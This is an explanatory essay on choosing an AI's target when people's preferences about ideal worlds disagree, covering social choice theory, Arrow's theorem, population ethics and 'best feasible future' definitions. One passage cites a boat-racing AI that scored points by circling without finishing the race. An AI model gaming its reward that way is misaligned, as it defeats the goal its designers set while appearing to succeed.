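# Defining a perfect universe for an AI when people's preferences disagree

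## The question and the terms it needs

AI alignment is the field concerned with getting artificial intelligence systems to pursue the goals people want. Much of the work is modest in scale, such as getting a chatbot to answer the question its user meant to ask. A larger problem, which philosophers and computer scientists discuss mainly with far more capable systems in mind, is what an AI should aim for if it could reshape the world. The obvious answer is the best possible outcome. Someone would tell the AI to make the most perfect universe, and the AI would work out the rest.

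That instruction does not yet set a definite goal. There may be no most perfect universe. If one more happy life always makes a universe better, then there is always a better universe, just as there is always a larger whole number. Even if a best universe exists, people disagree about what it is. One person may want a quiet, rural future, while another wants cities around distant stars. The AI must still act, and waiting for everyone to agree is also a choice, because it leaves things on their present course, which suits some people better than others.

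The need to act on one goal despite disagreement already arises on a small scale with today's language models. Companies train them partly on people's judgments of their answers, and those people often disagree. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that the usual training method then implicitly merges the conflicting judgments into one collective preference, rather than only estimating what people think. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likens the training objective to a hidden ballot box. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) reports that, in formal models of AI systems with many users, no single objective can satisfy every user at once.

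### The technical and the normative part

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides alignment into two parts. The technical part is how to encode values or principles in an artificial agent so that it reliably does what it ought to do. In one of Gabriel's examples of technical failure, an AI trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game went in circles, scoring highly without ever finishing the race. The normative part is which values or principles, if any, people ought to encode. An AI that carried out every instruction exactly as its owner meant it would solve the technical part but not the normative part, because it would still build a dreadful universe if its owner asked for one.

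Gabriel doubts that engineers can finish their part first and add the values later. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. This method suits moral theories that are also based on maximising something, such as total happiness in utilitarianism. It suits theories of rights less well, because a right rules out certain acts however much good they would do. The phrase "most perfect" also favours maximising theories, since it implies a maximum.

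In *Personal Universes*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019) divides the problem into three steps: extracting values from individual people, combining them in a way acceptable to all, and building a system that implements the result. He thinks the second step is the hardest and suspects that a "one size fits all" universe cannot work. To isolate that step, he assumes that some method will learn each person's values accurately. The assumption is generous, but even an AI that knew exactly what everybody wanted would face people who wanted incompatible things.

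Gabriel proposes finding principles that people can accept as fair while they continue to disagree about other questions, rather than looking for the correct morality. He draws on the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about how to live. Even someone who had found the moral truth probably could not convince everyone else by evidence and argument, and building it into a powerful AI would impose it on them.

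### Three people and three worlds

Suppose the AI can bring about exactly three futures. Garden is small and traditional, Stars is vast and keeps expanding, and Bliss is permanent pleasure for everyone in it. Three people, Ada, Ben and Chen, have a say, and the numbers show how strongly each person favours each future.

| World | Ada | Ben | Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Stars | 6 | 10 | 0 |
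| Bliss | 0 | 3 | 10 |

Garden, Stars and Bliss are worlds. A world here is a complete way things could go, including everyone's life in it. Garden with a few starships added would therefore be a fourth world, and all three people would have to rank it separately.

A preference ordering is one person's ranking of the worlds from best to worst. Ada's is Garden, Stars, Bliss; Ben's is Stars, Bliss, Garden; Chen's is Bliss, Garden, Stars. In the standard framework, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out, an ordering must be complete, so that the person can compare any two worlds, and transitive, so that someone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. Real people's preferences can fail either condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the case of a person who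 cannot say which would be worse, the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. Its other example is a row of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker may find every cup as good as its neighbour and still much prefer the first to the last, which breaks transitivity. Ada's, Ben's and Chen's orderings meet both conditions, so any difficulty they cause comes from disagreement alone.

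An ordering contains no intensities. Ada and Ben both have a second choice, but Ada's is a fairly happy compromise and Ben's is a poor one. To record this one needs utilities. A utility is a number expressing how strongly a person favours a world, on that person's own scale. One way to arrive at such numbers uses lotteries. Give Ada's favourite 10 and her least favourite 0, then ask what gamble between them she would find exactly as good as Stars for certain. If her answer is a 60% chance of Garden and a 40% chance of Bliss, Stars gets

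0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

By the same method, Ben considers getting Bliss for certain as good as a gamble with a 30% chance of Stars and a 70% chance of Garden, so his score for Bliss is 3.

Utility here describes a person's preferences, though economists once used the word for an amount of pleasure. Ada gives Bliss 0 even though she knows it is full of pleasure. Her 0 marks only the lowest of her three worlds, much as 0 °C marks a chosen point rather than the absence of heat. The lottery method also doesn't show that Ada's 10 stands for as strong a wish as Ben's 10, so adding the two together requires a further assumption.

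An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many people's orderings or utilities into one choice or ranking. Majority voting between pairs of worlds is such a rule, and so is letting Ada decide everything. The result can serve as the AI's target, the single goal or ranking of outcomes that the AI is built to pursue. Designers might apply the rule themselves and give the AI a finished target, or they might leave the AI to settle the conflict, in which case it acts as an arbiter.

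The Pareto condition requires that if everyone prefers one world to another, the rule must rank it higher too. This is one of the least controversial conditions a rule might have to meet. The encyclopedia's article on social choice illustrates a known objection with a duel. Two men may both prefer fighting to not fighting, but only because each overestimates his chances, so their agreement seems a poor reason to hold the duel. This objection depends on the outcome being uncertain, though, and it loses most of its force when people compare worlds they know in full detail. The condition's main weakness is that it settles little. For every pair among Garden, Stars and Bliss, at least one of the three people disagrees with the other two, so the condition does not exclude any of these worlds.

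A tie occurs when the rule ranks two or more worlds equally at the top. Some rules often produce ties. One crude rule, for example, treats two worlds as equal whenever one person prefers the first and another prefers the second. Under that rule, Ada, Ben and Chen's preferences would produce a three-way tie, and the AI would still have no basis for choosing. A majority cycle is a different failure, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so no world beats all the others.

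### What people want and what is good for them

So far the numbers in the table have represented what Ada, Ben and Chen want, but a designer could use them to represent at least three different things. The first is what each person says they prefer now, and Chen says that Bliss is best. The second is what each person would want if they were better informed and had reflected more, which philosophers call an extrapolated preference. After a year of reading and argument, Chen might prefer something else. The third is what is good for each person, since Bliss might be good or bad for Chen whatever Chen thinks of it, now or later.

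Gabriel finds problems with each of these options. People's actual preferences can harm them, for example through ignorance or addiction. Preferences can also adapt to misfortune, so that someone who has never had much hope asks for little. Some preferences are about how other people live, and an AI that automatically counted these could end up restricting those people. Better information removes mistakes, but a well-informed person can still want to hurt somebody.

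What is good for a person, which philosophers call well-being, avoids some of this but is itself disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts the theories into three families. Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it is getting what one wants. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, perhaps friendship or knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them. If the hedonists are right, Bliss is probably the best world for Ada, although she ranks it last. On the simplest desire theory, it is the worst of the three for her.

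A survey offers some evidence about how common Chen's taste is. In *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues asked 2,392 people in nine countries and regions to choose their ideal levels of various good things. Fewer than one in ten chose the top of the happiness scale, which meant only happiness and no sadness ever, while more than a third chose complete health. Even when offered an imaginary pill of eternal youth, only 29.3% wanted to live forever, and the median answer was 120 years. So a designer who assumes everybody wants the maximum of every good thing will be wrong about most people. However, the respondents rated one quality at a time and never compared whole worlds. A hedonist can also reply that most of them were mistaken about their own good.

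In the same survey, people in China, Hong Kong, India and Japan chose lower levels for their own lives than people in the other five countries, averaging about 74 out of 100 compared with 80. For society, the averages were about 71 and 73, with no reliable difference between the groups. This similarity is weak support for a shared target, partly because each respondent was describing an ideal for their own country, and partly because two people can both want a lot of morality in society but mean opposite things by it.

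Researchers still disagree about which of these an AI should follow. *Position* (2026) argues that AI should serve people's aspirations and not their flaws, because even coherent and locally accepted preferences often make societies work badly. It proposes a floor of non-negotiable objectives and accepts that this would exclude a vast array of people's actual preferences. Someone would have to decide where to set the floor, and people disagree about that too. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to the idea of one powerful AI that maximises humanity's combined preferences. They would rather have many AI systems, each following standards that suit its role and that the people affected have negotiated. If that happens, nobody will need to choose between Garden and Stars for everyone. The problem of defining a perfect universe arises in full only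 if one system, or a few acting together, can decide for everyone.

### Why the choice weighs more than a law

Ordinary laws also impose some people's ideals on others, and societies accept this. But the next parliament can repeal a law, and a law usually applies only inside the country that passed it. A very powerful AI might have neither limit. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960, in a passage Gabriel quotes, that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with had better be quite sure its purpose is the one they really desire. Gabriel also compares advanced AI with the Internet, whose basic design still shapes how it works everywhere, despite many governments' efforts to adapt it locally.

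Strong optimisation makes matters worse, because a target that is almost right can have a disastrous optimum. The target may also reflect moral errors. Earlier generations accepted serious injustices as normal, and Gabriel thinks it would be a mistake to tie AI too closely to present-day morality, which may contain similar errors. These problems matter less if people can still stop and redirect the AI, much as they can amend a law. If they cannot stop it, they in effect choose its target only once.

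### Four questions for any proposal

Proposals for choosing the target differ in what they take as input: orderings, utilities, extrapolated preferences, or something that does not come from people's wishes. They also differ in how they settle disagreement. The remaining questions are who loses and what happens in a tie.

The rule that lets Ada decide uses only her ordering as input. It settles disagreement by ignoring everyone else, so Ben gets Garden, his worst world, while Chen happens to do rather well. If Ada were indifferent between her two best worlds, the rule would need a tiebreaker, perhaps a coin toss or Ben's preference. A ranking that the designers fix in advance, without consulting anybody, uses no input from the three. It can easily avoid ties, but it might put Stars above Garden even if Ada, Ben and Chen all came to prefer Garden.

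## Whether a best possible world exists

Designers who rank possible universes in advance give the AI a definite one to build only if their ranking includes a best universe. In *The Best of All Possible Worlds*, a set of extracts from his early eighteenth-century *Theodicy*, the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz argued that the true ranking must include one. He held that God surveyed infinitely many possible worlds and, being perfectly wise and good, could not have chosen one while a better one was available, because a lesser good that stands in the way of a greater one is a kind of evil.

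The great deal of suffering in this world seems a decisive objection to Leibniz's claim that it is the best possible one. Leibniz answered that everything in a world is connected, so removing even the smallest evil would produce a different world that was less good overall. He admitted that he could not show this in detail and inferred it from the fact that God had chosen this world. An AI's designers can't make the same inference, because it requires a chooser already known to be perfect. On his account, some people are miserable because the best plan includes their misery. God has other aims besides the happiness of rational creatures, and the best whole can contain parts that could have been better.

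### How a ranking can lack a top

Leibniz knew of another objection, which does not depend on suffering. Suppose world 1 contains a million happy people, world 2 has one more happy person, world 3 has two more than world 1, and so on. Suppose also that each extra happy life makes a world better and leaves everyone else no worse off. Then for any number n, world n + 1 is better than world n, so none of these worlds is the best. The ranking has no top even though it is complete and transitive and everyone agrees on it.

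Strickland (2005), in *Determining the Best of All Possible Worlds*, reports that most philosophers came to accept this argument, usually after a sentence or two of discussion. He thinks the argument is strong because, although there may be a limit to how happy any one creature can be, there is no obvious limit to how many happy creatures a world can hold. The same goes for virtue and free will.

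Leibniz had two replies. The first was that a single creature can always be surpassed, but the universe can't, because it extends through all eternity and so is infinite. But infinite things can be improved too, since an endless row of people with headaches seems worse than the same row of people without headaches. The second was that God never acts without a reason. If there were a better world than every world, he would have had no reason to pick any of them and would have made nothing, just as he would not make a sphere if he had no reason to choose one size over another. Since there is a world, there must be a best one. This reply works only for someone who already believes in such a God. It also implies that God would create nothing if two worlds tied for best.

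Whether the lack of a best world matters in practice depends on whether value has an upper limit. Suppose world n has the value n/(n + 1), so the values are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. They approach 1 but never reach it, so again no world is best. But an AI that stopped at world 99 would have 0.99, and every later world is better by less than 0.01. If instead each extra life always adds a full unit, then wherever the AI stops, it gives up far more than it has achieved.

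A real AI would also have limited matter and energy. If those limits leave it only finitely many futures to choose from, and the ranking is complete and transitive, then at least one future has no other ranked above it. The AI could find such a future by comparing two, keeping the better one, and comparing it with the next until none are left. The possibility of always adding more to a world is therefore a bigger problem for a god with unlimited resources than for an AI.

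For a chooser who does face an endless series of better worlds, Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder, in *The Real Problem of No Best World*, imagine a god called Jove who picks world number 777 at random. As Kraay (2010) describes their proposal in *The Problem of No Best World*, the chooser first rules out unacceptable worlds, for instance any in which people live lives not worth living, and then draws at random from the rest. Kraay objects that the chooser could always do better by adding one to the random device's result, and that there is always a stricter standard of acceptability. These objections apply to a being that nothing could surpass, which is Kraay's subject, but designers of an AI need not promise that. They could settle for world 777 if they could agree on what counts as acceptable, and Ben might well refuse to accept Garden.

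### Goods that exclude each other

Strickland thinks the argument from endless addition goes wrong by treating goods one at a time. Some goods conflict, so more of one means less of another. Uniform laws of nature, for example, make the world predictable, but they also let a falling rock kill whoever stands under it. Where goods conflict, the best world has the best balance between them.

For example, suppose a world has 10 units to divide between two goods, and its value is the amount of the first multiplied by the amount of the second. An even split gives 5 × 5 = 25, a split of 6 and 4 gives 24, and putting everything into one good gives 0. There is exactly one best split, the even one. Now suppose someone else cares more about the first good and counts it twice in the multiplication. For that person, the even split scores 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, and a split of 7 and 3 scores 7 × 7 × 3 = 147.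 Each person has a different best world. Strickland grants that nobody can find the balance without knowing how much each good is worth.

The calculation also assumes that the 10 units are fixed. If one could keep adding happy planets without making the laws of nature less uniform, the conflict would never become severe enough to stop worlds from getting better. Strickland has shown only that a best world could exist.

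The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin argued in his essay *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988) that some of the great goods cannot exist together. Complete liberty for the powerful is incompatible with a decent life for the weak, and a society that always shows mercy will not always do justice. Better technology would not remove these conflicts, because they follow from what the goods are. He therefore thought that a perfect whole, in which all good things exist together, was incoherent as well as unattainable.

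If Berlin is right, no world contains every good. Leibniz would have agreed, since he thought a world containing only virtue would be poorer, much as King Midas was poorer when he had only gold. Some compromise among the goods could still be best. To rule that out, one must also assume that the conflicting goods have no common measure, so that nobody can say how much mercy makes up for a given loss of justice. Berlin believed this too, and it undermines the idea of a best possible world more than his first claim does.

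### Worlds that cannot be compared

The main argument that some things have no common measure is the small-improvement argument. Joseph Raz gave a version of it in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), and Ruth Chang developed it in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002). Suppose that a fourth person, Dana, thinks hard about Garden and Stars and finds neither better than the other. If she regarded them as exactly equal, anything better than Garden would also have to be better than Stars. Garden-plus is Garden with one more fine day every summer. Dana is sure that it is better than Garden, but she still doesn't find it better than Stars, because one fine day is far too small a difference to decide between them. So she doesn't regard Garden and Stars as equally good, even though she finds neither better.

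Raz concluded that such options are incomparable. Chang thinks they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being on a par. A common objection is that one world may really be better and Dana can't tell which. Another is that "better" is vague, like "bald", with no sharp boundary. Both objections have some force against claims about what is truly good. They matter less for an AI that works from preferences, because a gap in Dana's preferences already violates the requirement that her ordering be complete, whether or not one world is truly better.

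Strickland replies with a chain of comparisons. Suppose world A has 100 units of one good and 5 of another, while world B has 5 of the first good and 100 of the second. The two worlds look incomparable. But a poor world with 5 units of each good is plainly worse than A. Adding one unit of the second good hardly changes the poor world, so it must still be comparable with A. Adding more units one at a time eventually turns it into B. Since no single step could have destroyed comparability, Strickland concludes that A and B were comparable all along. But reasoning of this form proves too much, because it would also show that the first and last of the thousand cups of coffee taste the same.

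Incomparability differs from a tie because even the smallest bonus would break a tie, and adding a fine day to Garden did not settle Dana's choice. An AI arbiter that treats incomparable worlds as tied can go wrong over several decisions. Suppose it may switch plans whenever Dana does not consider the new plan worse than the old one. It could switch from Garden-plus to Stars, and later from Stars to plain Garden. Both switches would follow the rule, but Dana would end up with a world she is certain is worse than the one she started with.

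### How many people there should be

Worlds can also differ in who exists, and population ethics is the branch of philosophy about how to rank such worlds. Derek Parfit set out its central puzzle in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The puzzle goes roughly as follows, where numbers represent how well each life goes and 0 is a life on the border of being worth living.

One world contains a million people, each at a welfare level of 100. Adding another million people far away, at 10, seems not to make things worse, because their lives are worth living and their existence harms nobody. Bringing everyone to 60 then seems a clear improvement, because it raises the total from 110 million to 120 million, raises the average from 55 to 60, and removes the inequality. If the ranking is complete and transitive, two million people at 60 are therefore better than one million at 100. Repeating the two steps,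 with slightly worse added lives each time, eventually produces an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. Each repetition is an improvement by the same reasoning, so this population is better than the million at 100. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Anyone who rejects it must reject one of the steps or give up transitivity.

Each of the main theories requires giving up something different. The table compares a small, very happy world with a large one whose people have lives barely worth living. The total view adds up everyone's wellbeing. A critical-level view first subtracts a fixed amount (5 in the table) from each person's wellbeing, so only wellbeing above that level counts in a world's favour.

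| World | People | Wellbeing of each | Total view | Critical level of 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 million | 90 | 90 million | 85 million | 90 |
| Large | 100 million | 2 | 200 million | −300 million | 2 |

Large is better on the total view, which is the Repugnant Conclusion again. Small is better on the other two methods, but one of them, the critical-level view, implies that adding a million people in agony to an existing world is better than adding the hundred million mildly happy people. Adding the mildly happy people would lower the world's value by 300 million, while adding the people in agony, at −90 each, would lower it by only 95 million.

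Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no formula avoids all of these problems, if one accepts a short list of conditions weaker than Parfit's. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011) gives a version with five conditions. One is that a perfectly equal population is better than another of the same size if everyone in the first is better off than everyone in the second. Another is that there is some number of miserable lives such that adding them is no better than adding lives worth living, however many of the latter are added. Each of the five is hard to deny, and no transitive ranking satisfies them all. Leaving some populations unranked does not help, because the proof does not assume that every pair of populations is ranked.

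This doesn't prove that no world is best. Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion because they think intuitions about billions of lives are unreliable, and anyone who accepts it can use the total view. But Arrhenius proved that every ranking of populations has some implication that most people find very hard to believe, so whoever writes the AI's target has to choose which of these implications to accept. They cannot easily settle this by polling, because the extra people in Stars do not exist if the AI builds Garden, and nobody can ask them beforehand.

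### Whether people want the maximum

The endless series also relied on the premise that more of a good thing is always better. Hornsey and colleagues surveyed people in nine regions, and their answers about happiness and living forever showed that most did not want ever more of a good thing in their own lives. The researchers then repeated the survey in 27 countries, recruiting 6,874 people and analysing responses from 5,650 after excluding those who lived elsewhere or failed an attention check (the abstract gives the number as 6,239).

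The results were much the same. Ideals for the self mostly fell between 70 and 80 out of 100, with national averages from 64 in South Korea to 84 in Mexico. The researchers classed six places as holistic, meaning that Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism had been the main influence on their culture. People in those places averaged 72, compared with 78 for people elsewhere. The two groups' ideals about society again showed no reliable overall difference, though people in the non-holistic countries wanted somewhat more freedom and creativity.

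The researchers give good reasons to doubt that the gap between holistic cultures and others arises only because people in some countries avoid the ends of a scale. The gap remained when respondents typed in their ideal lifespan instead of using a scale. Asked to imagine eternal youth, they gave a median of 100 years in the holistic cultures and 150 elsewhere. Indonesia and the Philippines, which are Asian but not holistic by this definition, had some of the highest ideals. Still, the cultural grouping accounted for only about 3% of the variation in people's ideals for themselves, after the researchers controlled for age, income and other factors. Giving each culture its own perfect universe would therefore leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

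Asking people about one good at a time doesn't reveal how they would trade one good for another, and it leaves a happiness score of 75 hard to interpret. One respondent might want some sadness because it gives joy depth, much as Leibniz thought a little evil makes the good easier to notice. Another might just find 75 to be plenty. An AI that could provide the depth without the sadness should perhaps raise the first person to 100 and leave the second at 75. Someone with modest wishes for their own life may still think a universe with more people in it is better, but respondents weren't asked about that.

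### A best future defined by percentile

*No Easy Eutopia* (Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) uses a definition that works even if no best possible world exists. It calls a future "best feasible" if it is as good as the 99.99th percentile of the ways things could go, so that only one future in ten thousand is better. A near-best future, or eutopia, has at least 90% of that value, and a mostly-great future has at least 50%.

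Expressing a future's value as a percentage requires a scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, then place other futures on the scale by comparing them with gambles between those two, the same method that gave Ada her utilities. Unlike Ada's utilities, which measure what she wants, their numbers are meant to measure how good a future is according to some moral view.

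Moorhouse and MacAskill then describe a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to live on Earth or beyond it and to do almost anything that harms nobody else. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and artificial minds hardly suffer. Most people would surely take this over a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance of extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill share this intuition, but they conclude that on most plausible moral views the common-sense utopia falls far short of the best possible future.

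One argument is that a single flaw can remove most of a future's value without its inhabitants noticing. If pleasure is all that matters, rich and varied lives waste resources that could have supported far more bliss. If knowledge and friendship matter too, a universe of blissful machines lacks nearly everything of value. Some environmentalists would want most of space left untouched, while other people would consider those empty planets an enormous waste. Often every option involves a major loss on some reasonable view.

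MacAskill's (2025) *Better Futures* series includes a toy model in which the value of a future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile, the model's benchmark for the best feasible future, is worth about 0.48. With these numbers, fewer than 2% of futures would count as even mostly great.

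Their other reason is scale. On views such as total utilitarianism, value grows in proportion to the resources used well. MacAskill estimates that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society filling the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. The common-sense utopia, which stays within the solar system, would achieve much less.

Someone who finds this absurd might cap value at a level low enough that the common-sense utopia gets halfway to it. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that it then matters how one counts bad things. Suppose good and bad things have separate limits of the same size. If one solar system of happiness is enough to get halfway to the upper limit, the same amount of misery gets halfway to the lower one. A civilisation spanning ten thousand billion billion stars, with misery around just one of them, then scores at most 1 − 0.5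 = 0.5, so the misery around that one star is enough to keep it from being mostly great.

The alternative is to subtract the bad from the good first and apply the ceiling afterwards. This makes a mostly-great future easy to reach, but it has an odd consequence. If a million galaxies of misery were exactly balanced by happiness elsewhere, the universe would be no better than extinction, but adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make it count as mostly great.

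### Objections to the narrow target

A lot depends on the assumption that a moral view can compare any two futures, which MacAskill calls "a very substantive assumption" in a footnote. If the small-improvement argument is sound, many futures may be neither better nor worse than the best feasible one, and it makes no sense to ask whether they reach 90% of its value. The percentile can also hide differences in value among the very best futures. A reader of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary posted by MacAskill and finm (2025) (finm is Moorhouse's user name), asked whether anything important happens in the top 0.01%. On a sufficiently extreme view, most value would lie there, so a "near-best" future would be far from the best.

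The toy model is also sensitive to its assumptions. Every factor lies between 0 and 1, so no future can be worse than extinction, though some surely could be. The model also treats the factors as independent. If they rose and fell together, perhaps because a wise society gets most things right and a foolish one gets most things wrong, the average value with five factors would be 1/6, about five times as high. Moorhouse makes the general point himself in the discussion under the summary. There the researcher Carl Shulman adds that if value is so fragile, fixing one factor leaves many others wrong and the future still a failure. Nobody knows how many factors there are, but MacAskill answers that Shulman's point holds for a hundred and perhaps not for five.

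Forethought considers someone who is undecided between three of these moral views and has equal confidence in each. The common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on the view without a ceiling and 0.8 on each of the two views with one. The average is 0.53, which would make it mostly great after all. But averaging this way treats the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally important on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this, because the best feasible future depends on the size of the universe. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that humanity could affect a region more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone averaging this way would have had to cut the weight of the view without a ceiling to less than a billionth of what it was, just because of this discovery. Their objection is reasonable, but their preferred methods for setting the weights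 are also open to dispute, and they say they don't want to push strong conclusions here.

In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online question session, Moorhouse warns that a world worth a tiny percentage of the best may sound barren, even though its joy and freedom would be real and could exceed everything humanity has enjoyed so far.

A reader in the same thread questions whether anyone should aim for the best possible world, rather than look for reliable improvements from wherever society is now. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves doubt that people will find the narrow target, whether by reflecting until they agree or by trading with each other. MacAskill partly shares the reader's view. He thinks that committing today to a particular vision of the ideal would be a great mistake, and he would rather aim for what he calls viatopia, a condition from which society can steer itself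 towards near-best futures, whatever those turn out to be. Steady improvement removes the need to know which world is best, but people must still agree on which changes are improvements, and Ada, Ben and Chen do not agree on any move between their three worlds.

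## A vote among rival ideal worlds

When people disagree about which changes are improvements, they often vote. Suppose the AI holds a vote on each pair of worlds, using only people's orderings. Ada and Chen prefer Garden to Stars, so Garden wins by 2 to 1. Ada and Ben prefer Stars to Bliss, so Stars wins by 2 to 1. Ben and Chen prefer Bliss to Garden, so Bliss wins by 2 to 1. Whichever world the AI builds, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative.

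This is Condorcet's paradox, which the French thinker Nicolas de Condorcet published in 1785. An option that beats every other option in head-to-head votes is called a Condorcet winner, and here there isn't one.

Each voter in the example has consistent preferences. The votes form a cycle because a different majority decides each one. Only Ada is in both the majority for Garden over Stars and the majority for Stars over Bliss, so only she has to prefer Garden to Bliss. The other two prefer Bliss and outvote her.

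If the AI ran a knockout contest instead, whoever set the schedule could choose the winner. If Garden meets Stars first, Garden advances and then loses to Bliss. If Stars meets Bliss first, Garden wins the final, and if Bliss meets Garden first, Stars wins it.

The problem arises only with three or more worlds. For a choice between two, the mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule that gives a result for every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and makes an option win if it was already winning or tied and voters then switch to it.

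### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that replacing majority rule with a more sophisticated rule does not remove the difficulty. *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, presents his result this way. When a finite group of people ranks more than two options, no rule for turning their rankings into a group ranking meets all five of the following conditions.

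| Condition | What it requires | A rule that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for every possible combination of orderings | A rule that gives no result when everyone has a different favourite |
| Social ordering | The result is always a complete and transitive ranking, perhaps with ties | Majority voting on each pair |
| Pareto condition | If everyone prefers one world to another, the group ranking puts it higher | A fixed ranking with Stars above Garden, whatever people want |
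| Non-dictatorship | There is no one person whose preferences always prevail | Letting Ada decide |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's ranking of two worlds depends only on how each person ranks those two | Giving 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third (the Borda rule) |

The last condition is the hardest to grasp. Under the points rule, Garden, Stars and Bliss get 6 points each. If Ben moves Bliss above Stars, Stars drops to 5 points and falls behind Garden, although nobody has changed how they rank Garden against Stars.

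The first condition is also more demanding than it looks, because three people can rank three worlds in 2,197 combinations, counting ties, and the rule has to produce a proper ranking for each.

### Why the conditions conflict

*From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow* (D'Antoni, 2024) gives a proof that builds on the voting paradox. If we assume for simplicity that there are no ties, the proof for three people reduces to checking eight rules.

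Independence means that the rule must rank each pair of worlds based only on who prefers which. If all three people prefer the same world, the Pareto condition requires the rule to rank that world higher. In every other case, one person disagrees with the other two.

Next, a person who prevails alone on one pair must prevail alone on every pair. Suppose the rule puts Garden above Stars when only Ada wants that. Ada ranks the worlds Garden, Stars, Bliss, while Ben and Chen both rank them Stars, Bliss, Garden. The group ranking puts Garden above Stars, because Ada prevails there, and Stars above Bliss, because everyone agrees. By transitivity, it must also put Garden above Bliss, which only Ada wants. By independence, she prevails alone on Garden against Bliss whatever anyone thinks of Stars. Similar arguments extend her power to the remaining pairs.

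The rule therefore depends only on whether Ada prevails alone against the other two, whether Ben does, and whether Chen does. Each answer is yes or no, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible rules.

- If nobody prevails alone, the rule is majority voting, and the orderings of Ada, Ben and Chen produce a cycle.
- If everybody prevails alone, the minority always wins, and the same orderings produce a cycle in the opposite direction.
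- If exactly two people prevail alone, say Ada and Ben, a different combination produces a cycle. Let Ada rank the worlds Bliss, Garden, Stars; Ben Stars, Bliss, Garden; and Chen Bliss, Stars, Garden. Ada alone gets Garden above Stars, Ben alone gets Stars above Bliss, and everyone wants Bliss above Garden.
- If exactly one person prevails alone, say Ada, she also wins whenever someone joins her, because her opponent is then alone and loses. She is a dictator.

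The last case covers three rules, one for each possible dictator, and these are the only rules that never produce a cycle. There are 128 rules to check with four people and more than two billion with six, but D'Antoni gives a general procedure that, for any rule without a dictator, finds a combination of orderings that produces a cycle. Adding more worlds does not help, because people might agree about all of them except three.

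### What the theorem leaves open

The political scientist William Riker took Arrow's theorem as proof that government by the will of the people is impossible. The economist Amartya Sen concluded, more mildly, that rankings contain too little information for good collective decisions.

Riker claims more than Arrow proved. Arrow showed that every rule fails for some combination of orderings, but a rule could still work well for nearly all the combinations that actually occur. If Chen adopted Ada's ordering, majority voting would rank the three worlds without difficulty. The theorem also doesn't show that every compromise is bad. Garden might be a decent choice for the three of them, but a majority vote on each pair can't establish that.

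Sen's point concerns how strongly people hold their preferences, which Arrow's framework leaves out because Arrow thought that comparing one person's utility with another's had no meaning. The encyclopedia illustrates the omission with a proposal to take money from Peter and give it to Paul. Paul is for it and Peter is against it, and their orderings are the same whether Paul needs the money to eat or wants another Bugatti.

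### Preferences that fit on a line

One way out is to give up the first condition and hope that certain combinations of orderings never arise. Suppose the possible worlds differed only in whether people settle none, half or all of the galaxy. Someone who wants none of it settled would probably prefer half to all, and someone who wants all of it settled would probably prefer half to none. Such preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options lie along a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction.

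The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if an odd number of voters all have single-peaked preferences along the same line, majority voting produces a proper ranking. The winner is the median voter's favourite, which has as many other voters' favourites on one side as on the other.

Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that no arrangement of the options along a line makes the paradox's orderings single-peaked. One of the three worlds must be in the middle, and nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle one last. But Ada ranks Bliss last, Ben ranks Garden last and Chen ranks Stars last, so none of the three can be in the middle.

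Designers cannot order people to have single-peaked preferences, but discussion may help. The encyclopedia cites evidence that discussion sometimes brings people's preferences closer to fitting a common line, even when they still disagree about which point on it is best.

Cycles are very rare in national politics. *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox* (Van Deemen, 2014) treated the question as unsettled, but larger datasets have since appeared. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) derived rankings from post-election surveys in which more than 420,000 people in 59 countries rated parties or candidates. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) analysed ballots on which voters had ranked the options themselves.

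| Data | Elections or polls | Without a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| National elections, from surveys | 253 | 1 |
| Ranked-choice elections in the United States | 538 | 2 |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 14 |
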